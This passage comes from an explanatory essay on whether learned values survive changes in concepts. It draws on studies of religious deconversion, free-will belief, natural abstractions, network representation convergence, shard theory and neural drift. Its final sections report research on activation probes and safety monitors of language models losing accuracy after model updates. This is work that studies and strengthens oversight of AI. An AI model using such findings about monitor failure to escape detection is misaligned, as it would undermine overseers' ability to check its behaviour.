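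Political views, by contrast, tend to shift when people leave religion. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) reports on eight samples totaling 11,017 people. Former believers were more liberal than current believers and, in the six adult samples combined, more liberal than people who had never been religious. In one sample of 1,857 adolescents and young adults, leaving religion predicted a move in a liberal direction over time. If former believers had only lost the influence of religion, they should have resembled people who were never religious. That they were more liberal suggests that some were reacting against their old religion.

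People may change their political opinions because their beliefs about how to achieve what they value have changed, even if their values haven't. A man who opposed gay marriage because he feared divine punishment may support it once he stops expecting the punishment. Political orientation combines values with beliefs about consequences and loyalty to a group, so a single scale can't show which of these changed.

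Losing faith can also be very painful. In *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, interviewees described fear of hell, a loss of safety, and anxiety about what other people would think, although the researchers also found a later stage of adaptation. In *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021) interviewed 18 people who had left demanding religious groups in Finland, and heard about guilt, sorrow and suffering "on an existential level". Dai used "mild" to describe the size of the change in ontology, though it is clearly the wrong word for what these people experienced. Their pain doesn't show that they have lost their values. A person who fears hell hasn't fully stopped believing in it, and people who leave such groups often lose friends and family as well as their beliefs.

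### Losing free will

It is unclear whether someone who learns that brains obey physical laws should regard free will as reduced to something physical or removed. Some people decide that free will was always a kind of physical process, others that it doesn't exist, and some avoid the choice by denying that people are purely physical.

Vohs and Schooler (2008) tested whether weakening belief in free will would make people less honest. Of 30 students, half read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick saying that free will is an illusion, and half read a passage by him on consciousness that didn't mention free will. The students then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer that, supposedly because of a fault, would show the answer unless they pressed a key. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear about 14 times on average, compared with about 10 in the other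 group. The difference was about 0.9 standard deviations (*d* ≈ 0.9), which is very large for a short reading exercise.

Buttrick and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 621 people and found almost no difference in cheating (*d* = 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero). Their participants' belief in free will hardly changed either, so the experiment didn't really test what happens when people lose that belief. Genschow and colleagues (2023), including Schooler, combined 145 experiments that tried to change belief in free will. On average, these experiments lowered it by about 0.3 standard deviations. After correcting for small samples and unpublished results, they found little evidence that this affected attitudes or behaviour.

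This is some evidence that honesty doesn't depend on believing in free will. But the participants only scored slightly lower on a questionnaire a few minutes after reading a passage. That is a much smaller change than coming to understand people differently, and they had no time to live with the idea.

A change is more likely to show up in support for retribution, because retribution depends on the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and many people think nobody can deserve this without free will. Shariff and colleagues (2014) found that people with weaker belief in free will were less supportive of punishment for its own sake, but no less supportive of punishment to prevent crime. The researchers then had a few dozen students read either an attack on free will or a neutral passage and recommend a prison sentence for a fictional killer. Those who read the attack recommended about five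 years on average, and the others about ten. Students who took a neuroscience course also became less retributive.

If these results are correct, the value that depended on free will weakened, while the other stayed the same. We would expect this if people follow through the consequences of removing a concept. But the experimental groups were small, and the analysis by Genschow and colleagues is a reason to expect the true effect to be smaller, if there is one. The correlation could also arise because wanting to see criminals suffer makes it easier to believe in free will.

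### Children and the concept of life

Children provide the clearest examples of replacement. In *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), the psychologist Susan Carey argued that young children understand animals mainly in terms of what they want and believe, and come to understand bodies as biological systems by about the age of ten. A young child may think that only active things are alive, and so that plants aren't. She may think of death as going away or as a kind of sleep. An older child thinks of life as something a body does and of death as its permanent end. On Carey's account, the older child has different concepts as well as more facts.

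Carey asked children about their beliefs, such as which things are alive and which of them eat or have bones. She didn't measure what they cared about before and after the change, and research that followed hers has mostly studied beliefs too. We can guess that children go on loving their parents, but it is harder to guess how their values apply at the edges of a concept. A child who doesn't want to hurt living things has to decide whether that includes trees once she learns that trees are alive, and it would be useful to know what children decide.

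Slaughter and Griffiths (2007) came closer by asking about fear. They interviewed 90 children aged four to eight and found that those with a better biological understanding of death feared it less, even after controlling for age and general anxiety. But they interviewed each child only once. The finding can also be explained without any change in values, because a child who thinks dead people are lonely underground has an extra reason to fear death.

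One participant in the discussion of Dai's essay suggested, as speculation, that a person's ontology and preferences develop together during childhood and then become harder to change. Adults would mostly add new rules to what they already have, while their children would grow up with different concepts and values. If this is right, researchers who compare adults before and after a conceptual shift will find little change in their values, because most of the change will be between parents and children.

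### Asking the same people twice

Most of these results rely on what people say about themselves, and someone who says her values haven't changed may be wrong. People tend to remember their earlier attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. A former believer who has slowly come to care less about strangers may sincerely report that she cares as much as ever. People may also believe their values have changed when they haven't. One participant in the discussion of Dai's essay described losing the belief that the universe has a meaning, being depressed for two weeks, and then loving life more than before. Only someone who had watched this person's choices could tell whether the values were new or the old ones had returned.

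Behaviour is better evidence, so the donations in Van Tongeren and colleagues' second study and the voluntary work in their third are especially useful. But only the third study measured behaviour both before and after people left religion, and even there, people might keep volunteering out of habit or because their friends do. People who break down after losing a belief may also stop answering surveys, which would leave participants who are more robust than people in general.

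A better study would record what people believe exists and what they will make sacrifices for, wait for some of them to change their minds about what exists, and then offer them the same choices again. It would have to include choices where the old and new ontologies favor different options. Otherwise, a stable result could mean that a value survived the shift or, as Dai suspects, that the person never used the new ontology to make a decision.

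The values that held up best in the existing studies were about things that both the old and new ontologies contain. A charity still helps children whether or not God exists, and prison still keeps a dangerous man off the streets whether or not he has free will. This stability is compatible with both innate reward circuitry and Pope's view that a learner never has a single ontology to lose. An AI system may differ, because its new ontology might contain nothing that corresponds to a child or a charity. How likely that is depends on whether different learners tend to divide the world into the same things.

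## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

A value can easily survive an ontological shift if the concept it depends on reappears in the new ontology. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to expect that such concepts usually will reappear. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposes that most human concepts summarise whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

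Different learners may not arrive at the same concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the argument that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, so the predictions don't seem to force a learner to use one set of concepts over another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for the conditions under which a concept can be recovered from any other model that makes the same predictions, whatever its structure.

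### When a translation must exist

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who could be the same learner before and after an ontological shift. Each has a model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas. Each model also contains a *latent variable*, a quantity the agent infers to explain what it observes. Alice's latent variable, Λᴬ, may have nothing obvious in common with Bob's, Λᴮ.

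Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions. One is that the agents agree on the observables, so that both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. The other is *mediation*, which means that each agent's latent explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Once an agent knows the value of its latent, learning X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

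For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two sets of rolls of a loaded die, the die's bias mediates between them.

A further condition, *redundancy*, holds when either observable alone determines the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, any small patch of the frame in a photograph of a red bicycle shows that the bicycle is red. A *natural latent* is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

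According to the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then, in principle, calculate the value of hers.

To see why naturalness is enough, suppose Alice's latent is the bicycle's colour and Bob's latent leaves open whether it is red or blue. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's latent is known, so one patch would sometimes be red while the other was blue. But by redundancy the patches always match, so Bob's latent can't have left the colour open.

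In the other half of the proof, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by hearing X₁ again. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁. By the same argument it must also be a function of X₂, so it is redundant.

The first half of the proof does not use the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Anything redundant across X₁ and X₂ can be calculated from Bob's latent, even if it explains only a little of what X₁ and X₂ have in common. So whether the theorem protects a particular value depends mainly on whether the thing the person values shows up redundantly in what she observes.

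Temperature is the standard example. In a closed container of gas at equilibrium, measuring any medium-sized chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature of the whole, so temperature is nearly redundant across chunks. The molecules move chaotically, so the detailed states of chunks that are far apart are nearly independent given the temperature. These two properties make temperature approximately a natural latent. The definition of temperature used by De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent may refer to nothing once the agent adopts quantum physics, but its new model would still contain something corresponding to temperature.

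Few real quantities satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly, but redundancy holds only approximately because the batches can have different majorities if the coin is nearly fair.

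They measure the error as *entropy*, the average uncertainty that remains about a quantity, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, the translation error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows only the coin's bias can therefore name the majority with very little uncertainty. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up only 6 percent of the range.

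### What the guarantee leaves out

People often change their ontology because the old one made bad predictions, and the theorem doesn't cover observations that the old and new models predict differently. De Blanc's corridor agent expected to reach the right end three steps after leaving the left end, but it took four. Its old and new models differ on exactly what matters to its goal, so the theorem doesn't determine which of the five squares corresponds to its old third square.

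This limit is less severe than it sounds, because the agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. A physicist who moves from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's changes her mind about black holes but makes almost the same predictions about cricket balls. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to survive into theories nobody has thought of yet. However, the new theory also has to explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which a learner with a patchy model may not manage.

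Also, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's might be too complicated for anyone to find or compute. Arbital's imaginary program that predicts a webcam by simulating an alien civilisation could satisfy mediation perfectly, but searching its variables for the temperature of the room would still be hopeless. Wentworth and Lorell accept that two agents who want to communicate would have to work out which words refer to which latents, and that this would be hard.

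There is an intuitive argument that learners will often represent natural latents directly. A natural latent contains as little information as any mediating variable can, so a system with limited capacity saves space by using it to make predictions. It also contains all the information that is redundant across the observables, so it is useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. The argument doesn't prove that any particular learner will behave this way.

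The theorem also doesn't address whether a learner keeps caring about a concept. Warmth is close to being a natural latent, so Arbital's warmth-loving species has an excellent translation of it available, but its members could still stop valuing warmth. The theorem can show that a concept is still there for a value readout to use, but something else has to connect the readout to the concept.

### Pain, personhood and fairness

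Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, coins and dice, but people care more about concepts such as *pain*. Whether pain satisfies the redundancy condition depends on how accurately people can detect it from each sign alone. Suppose a patient is in pain half the time, and an observer can tell whether she is in pain with 90 percent accuracy from either her face or her voice alone. Each sign then leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the theorem limits the translation error to 0.94 bits. But there was only one bit of uncertainty about her pain to begin with, so the guarantee is almost useless. With 99 percent accuracy, the limit would fall to 0.16 bits, nearly as low as in the coin example.

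When the guarantee is weak, the new model may still have a concept of pain, but the theorem doesn't ensure it. Dividing the observations differently may also help. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two halves of 500, because each half gives a good estimate of the bias and a single roll doesn't. Similarly, a morning with someone who has chronic pain reveals much more than a glance at her face, and so does an afternoon. A pain that lasts for a second and that she hides doesn't provide this repeated evidence. The redundant quantity might also be the display of pain, which a good actor can produce without feeling any.

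*Personhood* does much better on this test in everyday life. A minute of conversation, a photograph or a drop of blood is enough to tell that an ordinary adult is human, and almost everyone treats ordinary adult humans as persons. But the theorem's error is an average over all cases, so rare cases hardly affect it. If one case in a thousand is completely unclear, the error rises by only 0.001 bits. A concept of a person could therefore pass the test almost perfectly without settling the cases people argue about, such as whether a fetus, a chimpanzee or a computer copy of someone's brain is a person.

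*Fairness* is different again because it is a relation. If two children share a bag of sweets and one gets five, nobody can tell whether that was fair without knowing what the other got, so fairness is not redundant across the children's shares. It might be redundant across people's reactions, since if ten onlookers mostly agree about fairness, any one's opinion is a good guide to the others'. But the latent variable is then what these people *call* fair. A learner that needs to predict people would have a use for this variable even if it had no wish to treat anyone fairly.

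### Comparing trained networks

Researchers can check how similar the representations in different neural networks are. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They argued that few representations work for many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks favour simple solutions.

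Huh and colleagues mainly measured how much networks' nearest neighbours overlapped. They gave a vision network a set of images from Wikipedia and a language model the matching captions. For each item, they listed the ten items that each network treated as most similar to it, and calculated what fraction appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more like one another. Better language models also matched vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. On a set of 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the agreement was well above chance, though most of the neighbours still differed. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a major difference.

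Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise simply because networks get bigger. Wider networks produce more chance similarity, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images and measured how much similarity remained.

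This correction removed most of the evidence that larger networks were converging in their overall geometry. For centred kernel alignment, a widely used measure, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks became more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

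*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two properties, because the measures that survived were local but also ignored distances. The paper introduces a measure that covers the whole collection and still ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items in each network, then counts how many links two networks share. The number of shared links rose with network size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.968 across 204 pairs of networks.

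They then gave credit for a shared link or neighbour only to the extent that both networks also put the two items a similar distance apart. Under a tolerant standard, the scores kept about 85 percent of their original value. Under a stricter one they kept between 35 and 39 percent, and under an even stricter one, less than 6 percent. A stricter test inevitably lowers scores somewhat, but the tendency of larger networks to agree more also faded.

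The neighbour results may overstate how much the networks agree. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that in a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because nothing closer is available. With a larger collection, a vision network might match a photograph of a car with one of another car seen from the same angle, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks that had learned from the same kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62.

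The agreement stayed steady only when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood along with the collection, so that it always contained the nearest 1 percent of items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent. They conclude that the earlier studies, including Gröger and colleagues', had detected agreement about broad categories. The sample that You and colleagues used was the same size, so the same doubt applies to it. More recent language models also did not continue the upward trend when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

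Some evidence suggests that different learners do arrive at similar concepts. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes recent work that translated between networks' representations using only the internal geometry of each, without any matched examples, and applies the idea to recordings of brain activity. Koepke and colleagues object that results like these come from restricted settings, such as image collections with only 100 categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that a similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two networks represent the same thing.

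The kind of agreement that survives matters a good deal for values. A value readout that only needs to tell animals from cars could probably work with either of two networks that share broad categories. A readout that has to judge which of two injured dogs is suffering more depends on finer distinctions, and the vision and language networks diverge on those.

A person who changes her mind about physics still learns from the same kinds of data. Her case is therefore closer to that of two networks that both learn from text than to that of one that learns from images and another that learns from text. Networks that learn from the same kind of data also agree much better. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ordered descriptions of things within one category, such as different pictures of the same breed of dog. The correlations between models from different families were between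 0.94 and 0.98. This gives some support to the general convergence answer, although the models have similar designs and learned from much of the same human writing.

None of these studies followed a single learner through an ontological shift, and most of the images show things you can point at. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech. They also note that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans, which could make them converge on human-like concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

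### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, takes a middle position and compares concepts with the shapes of animals. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but look alike because both have to move quickly through water. Octopuses hunt in the same sea but look nothing like them, because the shark's shape suits an animal with a backbone and octopuses don't have one. The essay proposes that learners with similar environments and pressures will likewise converge on similar concepts, but that the result may depend on features of the learners that nobody has noticed.

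Some of these pressures apply to every learner. Computation always uses resources, so a good concept has to save effort. An exact physical description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, whereas a few are often enough for a learner that treats it as a single object with a position and a speed. The essay therefore suggests that aliens would probably have arithmetic and something like the concept of an object, but would probably lack concepts such as money or promises unless they studied life on Earth or learned from human data.

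The essay's best evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels a picture "apple" when people would. But someone who wants to fool it can add a pattern that people barely notice and make it label the apple a toaster with high confidence. Its concept of an apple matched the human one on ordinary photographs but differed on altered ones.

According to the essay, Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several versions of each image at different resolutions. The classifiers became much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, changing a cloud into a mountain gave it a dark outline and turned its white into snow. Changing an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and added spikes.

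If this is right, a network can learn human-like concepts from internet photographs, but only if it also has to recognise things at different scales. This supports the conditional convergence answer, since a design choice would lead equally capable systems to different concepts. However, the essay gives no figures for the improvement, and mistakes that look sensible to people are only indirect evidence about a classifier's concepts.

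The author applies the same idea to morality. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, learned a general concept of goodness. The author allows that it may have, but warns that its concept could resemble the human one in the way that the ordinary classifier's concept of an apple did. The difference might be invisible until a powerful system searched hard for whatever scored highest on its own concept. Behavioural tests in ordinary situations could miss the difference, just as ordinary photographs failed to reveal it in the classifier.

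One commenter disputed the distinction between natural concepts and concepts that different learners merely converge on. The commenter thought the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal, and that the two ideas therefore make nearly the same predictions. But the commenter also guessed that very different agents would not reach the concept of "good" as humans understand it, and left open that it could be a natural concept for predicting humans. The analysis of fairness suggested something similar, and a system might have the concept only to predict humans.

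Another commenter questioned whether any grouping of things is natural. Colours that are close together in one coordinate system can be far apart in another, so what counts as a cluster depends on how the learner measures similarity. A defender of natural abstractions replied that researchers in this area usually avoid the problem by using information theory. Mediation and redundancy depend on how much information one variable gives about another, which doesn't change when the scale is stretched or relabelled. This is a good but partial answer, because the theorem still requires both agents to divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂, and as the example of the sweets showed, that choice can determine whether a concept passes.

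### Concepts that come from goals

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because the learners are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't learn the concept of blue. A system with unlimited memory can store the right response to every situation and may never need general concepts. Defenders of the hypothesis that different learners arrive at the same concepts require the learners to have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood thinks that with all these requirements, they are close to claiming only that identical systems have identical concepts.

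Harwood's most relevant example for values is a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares, which start in a random pattern. A player can move around the grid and change the colour of any square. Two systems play the game, identical except in how they score points, and both have to use short programs. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and the other for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. Harwood expects the first to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". He hasn't run the experiment, but the prediction is plausible.

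A defender of the hypothesis replied that systems don't need similar goals and constraints to converge, and that a failure to converge without them would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. The systems do need an environment and goals that reward general abilities, and enough capability to acquire them. Similar senses matter less as capability grows. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared light, but they found both concepts useful once their science had advanced far enough. On this view, each environment has a definite set of natural concepts, and narrow or weak learners use different parts of it. Even an agent that cared only about the exact positions of certain atoms would use the natural concepts along the way, because they make prediction much easier.

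Harwood's game is a hard case for this reply, but a rather unfair one. The squares start out random, so a player can't learn anything about one half of the grid by looking at the other. Because the halves share no information, the only natural latent under the theorem is a trivial one that never varies. Nothing in the grid favors one way of dividing it up, so the division has to depend on the player's goal. The real world has far more structure, and a learner with almost any ambitious goal would have a use for the concepts of solid objects and temperature.

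Even so, some things people care about may be more like the top half of the grid. A gardener's concept of a weed groups plants that have little in common except that she doesn't want them. A botanist from another planet could know every fact about each plant and never group them that way. If a gardener cares about something like this, the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't imply that a different learner would share her concept.

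A gardener who studies botany will probably keep using the concept of a weed, even though her textbooks have no such category, because she still weeds the garden every weekend. A concept that isn't natural can survive in one mind if a value that depends on it keeps it in use. The value can do this only if it still influences what the learner does and notices as her other concepts change.

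## How a learned value can follow changing concepts

The gardener's concept of a weed lasts because she keeps using it. In 2022 Quintin Pope, the alignment researcher who defends general convergence, made a similar but broader argument in an online discussion. He thinks people need no special mechanism for handling ontological crises, because learning something like quantum mechanics never causes one.

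Pope argues that a person or an AI system has a distribution over many possible ontologies, rather than a single one, and draws on whichever seems to suit the circumstances. A physicist can think about wavefunctions at her desk and about colleagues and sandwiches at lunch. When she learned quantum mechanics, her distribution spread into a new region but still covered the old one. Pope says this spreading happens throughout learning, so a learner's existing values can usually accommodate it. He also points out that our ancestors never faced anything like the discovery of quantum mechanics, and he thinks we can explain why people handle it so well without supposing that evolution hard-coded a complicated way to do it.

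### How reward produces values

The argument rests on shard theory, an account of how values form that Pope developed with Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), uses the example of someone whose reward system activates when she sees her friend smile. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, in a step researchers call *credit assignment*. The result is a *shard*, a learned influence on her decisions that is active in certain contexts. When she is deciding how to spend a free evening, her friendship shard pushes her towards plans that include the friend.

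A shard forms around whatever concepts the learner was using when the reward arrived. Nobody had to define the shard as a function over a list of states, as the coin robot's designers did with its goal. Reward can later attach the shard to new concepts. If the woman trains as a psychologist and starts thinking about her friend's moods in clinical terms, some of those thoughts will lead to visits and smiles, and reward will strengthen those thoughts too.

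Pope also thinks that a value has no single "true" concept behind it. Someone who defines kindness on two different days will probably give two different definitions. He regards each as a sample from a range, and asking which is correct is like asking which sample from a bell curve is the real one. If he is right, a value can survive when any one definition of it is lost. But it also becomes harder to tell when the value itself has been lost, because the range can shift gradually until it no longer overlaps with the original one.

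### Keeping the old concepts or replacing them

Pope's argument combines two mechanisms that can fail in different ways. In the first, the learner keeps its old concepts and its value readout continues to use them. Wei Dai describes people who learn physics in the same way. In the second, the representation changes, and further learning retrains the readout to match.

If the learner keeps its old concepts, the value is safe only as long as the learner uses them when making the relevant decisions. A nurse who becomes a hospital manager, for example, may start to think in terms of bed-days and throughput. She still knows what a patient is, and she would still sit up all night with a sick neighbour. But if her concern for patients is active only when she thinks about patients, it may not affect the decisions she makes using a spreadsheet. Pope says that a learner picks an ontology that seems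 appropriate, and the one that predicts best may not be the one her values are attached to.

The philosophers Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, describe how a representation can change more deeply. They picture concepts as regions of a space whose axes are features, such as height and weight. Suppose a learner has to separate two groups, one near the centre of the space and the other surrounding it. No straight line divides them. The learner can keep the space and adopt a more complicated rule, that everything inside a certain circle belongs to the inner group. Or it can transform the space by replacing the vertical axis y with z = x² + y², the squared distance from the centre. The inner group then has lower values of z than the outer group, so a straight line can separate them.

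Clatterbuck and Gentry accept that there may be no real mathematical difference between these two solutions. But the two differ in how they affect later learning, which starts from the new space, where different things are close together than before.

The circular rule doesn't change the learner's other readouts, but the transformation can make one unusable. For example, the points (3, 4) and (3, −4) both map to x = 3, z = 25. A learner that valued things in the top half of the old space can no longer tell them from things in the bottom half. Retraining the readout won't help, because its input no longer contains the difference.

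Clatterbuck and Gentry don't discuss values, but another of their examples raises the same problem. If height and weight usually rise together, a learner can replace both with a single dimension, which they call "bulk". Each amount of bulk then implies a particular height, so a learner that cared about height would misjudge anything unusually tall for its weight. Clatterbuck and Gentry add that someone who remembers height and weight as separate dimensions may work out what bulk is made of, while someone who starts with bulk may not. This fits the suggestion in the discussion of Dai's essay that conceptual change affects values mostly between parents and children.

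### A rotating representation

Even if a new representation contains everything the old one did, the readout still has to extract it. As a toy illustration, suppose a learner represents its friend's welfare along one direction in its internal space, and its value readout measures activity along a direction at angle θ to the first. The readout then registers a share cos θ of any change in the friend's welfare. At first θ is zero, so the readout registers the whole change.

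Suppose further learning rotates the representation by 90° in steps of 1°, and nothing adjusts the readout. The readout registers 0.87 of the friend's welfare after 30 steps, 0.5 after 60 and nothing after 90, the same as after a single jump of 90°. But if something fully realigns the readout after every step, the angle never exceeds 1°, and the readout loses only 1 − cos 1°, or about 0.00015, before each correction.

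So gradual change helps only if something keeps correcting the readout, though the corrections can be partial. If each one removes half of the remaining angle, the angle settles at about 2° before each correction, and the readout loses 0.0006. If each removes only a fiftieth, the angle grows towards 50°, where the readout falls to 0.64. The error therefore depends on how fast the corrections work compared with how fast the concepts change.

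A learner that changes in small steps might correct itself without any outside signal. After a step of 1°, the old readout's judgments are still almost exactly right, so the learner can use them as labels for retraining the readout on the new representation. After a jump of 90°, they contain no information about the friend. Even with small steps, the learner would copy its own errors and might add new ones each time. An outside signal such as the friend's smile avoids this, but then the readout will follow whatever triggers the smile, even though a friend can smile while feeling miserable.

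### Drift in animal brains

Animal brains face a similar problem. As *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* recounts, Driscoll and colleagues recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Over days and weeks, the neurons gradually changed which places in the maze they responded to. A *decoder*, a program that works out what neural activity represents, became less accurate as more time passed after the researchers trained it.

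Neuroscientists call this *representational drift*. According to *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, they have also found it in the hippocampus and in areas that handle smell, sight, hearing and movement, while the animals' behaviour stayed the same.

Nobody has fully explained how the behaviour stays stable. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes one theory, that activity drifts mainly in a "null coding space" of directions that don't affect the readout. If many neurons carry the same information, some can change what they respond to without affecting their combined signal. Another theory is that the brain keeps adjusting to offset the drift. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* cites work by Eppler and colleagues in which random changes in the connections between neurons cause drift, while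 a form of learning compensates for them.

The size of each step may matter less than how the change is spread out. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, compared small changes across a whole population of neurons with abrupt jumps in a few neurons at a time. They showed that an adaptive readout can exploit the jumps to stay more stable, presumably because it can use the unchanged neurons to identify the ones that have changed. Drift in the mouse experiments also didn't look like an accumulation of small random steps. A learner might likewise find it easier to track a sudden change in a few of its concepts than a slow change in all of them.

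The mice show that a non-human learner can keep its behaviour while its internal code changes. But they never had to revise their concept of a maze. Animals in such experiments also usually keep getting rewards for correct choices, so their brains have a steady source of correction. And mice and humans inherited their brains from a common ancestor, so whatever keeps the readout stable could be an adaptation.

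### Fixed readouts in language models

Researchers can use language models to study what happens to a readout when nothing corrects it. They often use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. They can train a probe on one version of a model and apply it unchanged to a later version. This tests how much adjustment the model's own readouts would need, but it doesn't test those readouts themselves, which further training can adjust.

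Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. The probes had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that also contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Tsatsos then applied the probes to two successors of each base model. DeepSeek made one by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model, and the original developer made the other by turning the base model into a chat assistant.

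The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. Tsatsos measured their performance by *AUC*, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes' AUCs were between 0.88 and 0.93 on the original models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

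The probes kept more of the separation between the two kinds of request than the toy example predicts. For the four reasoning models, the cosine of the angle implies that 82 to 86 percent should remain, but the probes kept 88 to 98 percent. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output, which is the same idea as the null coding space.

However, AUC measures only how well a probe ranks requests. When Tsatsos used the probes to give yes-or-no verdicts on a different set of requests, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the reasoning models, the same probes wrongly flagged 38 to 68 percent. So a readout can rank cases about as well as before while its verdicts shift, and an agent that acts on those verdicts would behave differently.

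Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage. Duan trained probes on two chat models and tested them after various updates, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. After further training, 43 to 54 percent of the probes lost 0.05 or more of their AUC, depending on the training method. After *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, only 1.9 percent did.

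The damage depended heavily on the concept. Across all the updates, the loss was this large for 57 percent of the probes that detected personal information, such as phone numbers, but for only 8 percent of those that detected requests a model should refuse. Duan suggests that narrow features may be easier to displace than broad ones like harmfulness, though some of the training also targeted personal information directly.

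The refusal probes used the same collection of requests as Tsatsos's, which may partly explain why Tsatsos found so little damage. But even on that collection, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that the scores of standard probes on a smaller model fell by 0.08 to 0.10 after the model was trained to refuse harmful requests. Probes that described each request by its similarity to a set of reference texts lost less than 0.05. A value that works by comparison with remembered examples might hold up better too, because a new representation can move all the examples together.

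In most cases where Duan's old probes failed on an updated model, the model still contained the information they had been reading. New probes trained on the updated models recovered 98 percent of the lost performance in the median case. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activity back to the old. All 111 probes that needed repair regained at least half of their lost performance or rose above 0.70. But the method requires the old model's activity, and a person can't rerun her brain as it was ten years ago.

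Readouts can also fail quickly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on models still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map that could rotate, stretch and shift the new representation restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift, so the toy example leaves out much of what happens in a real network.

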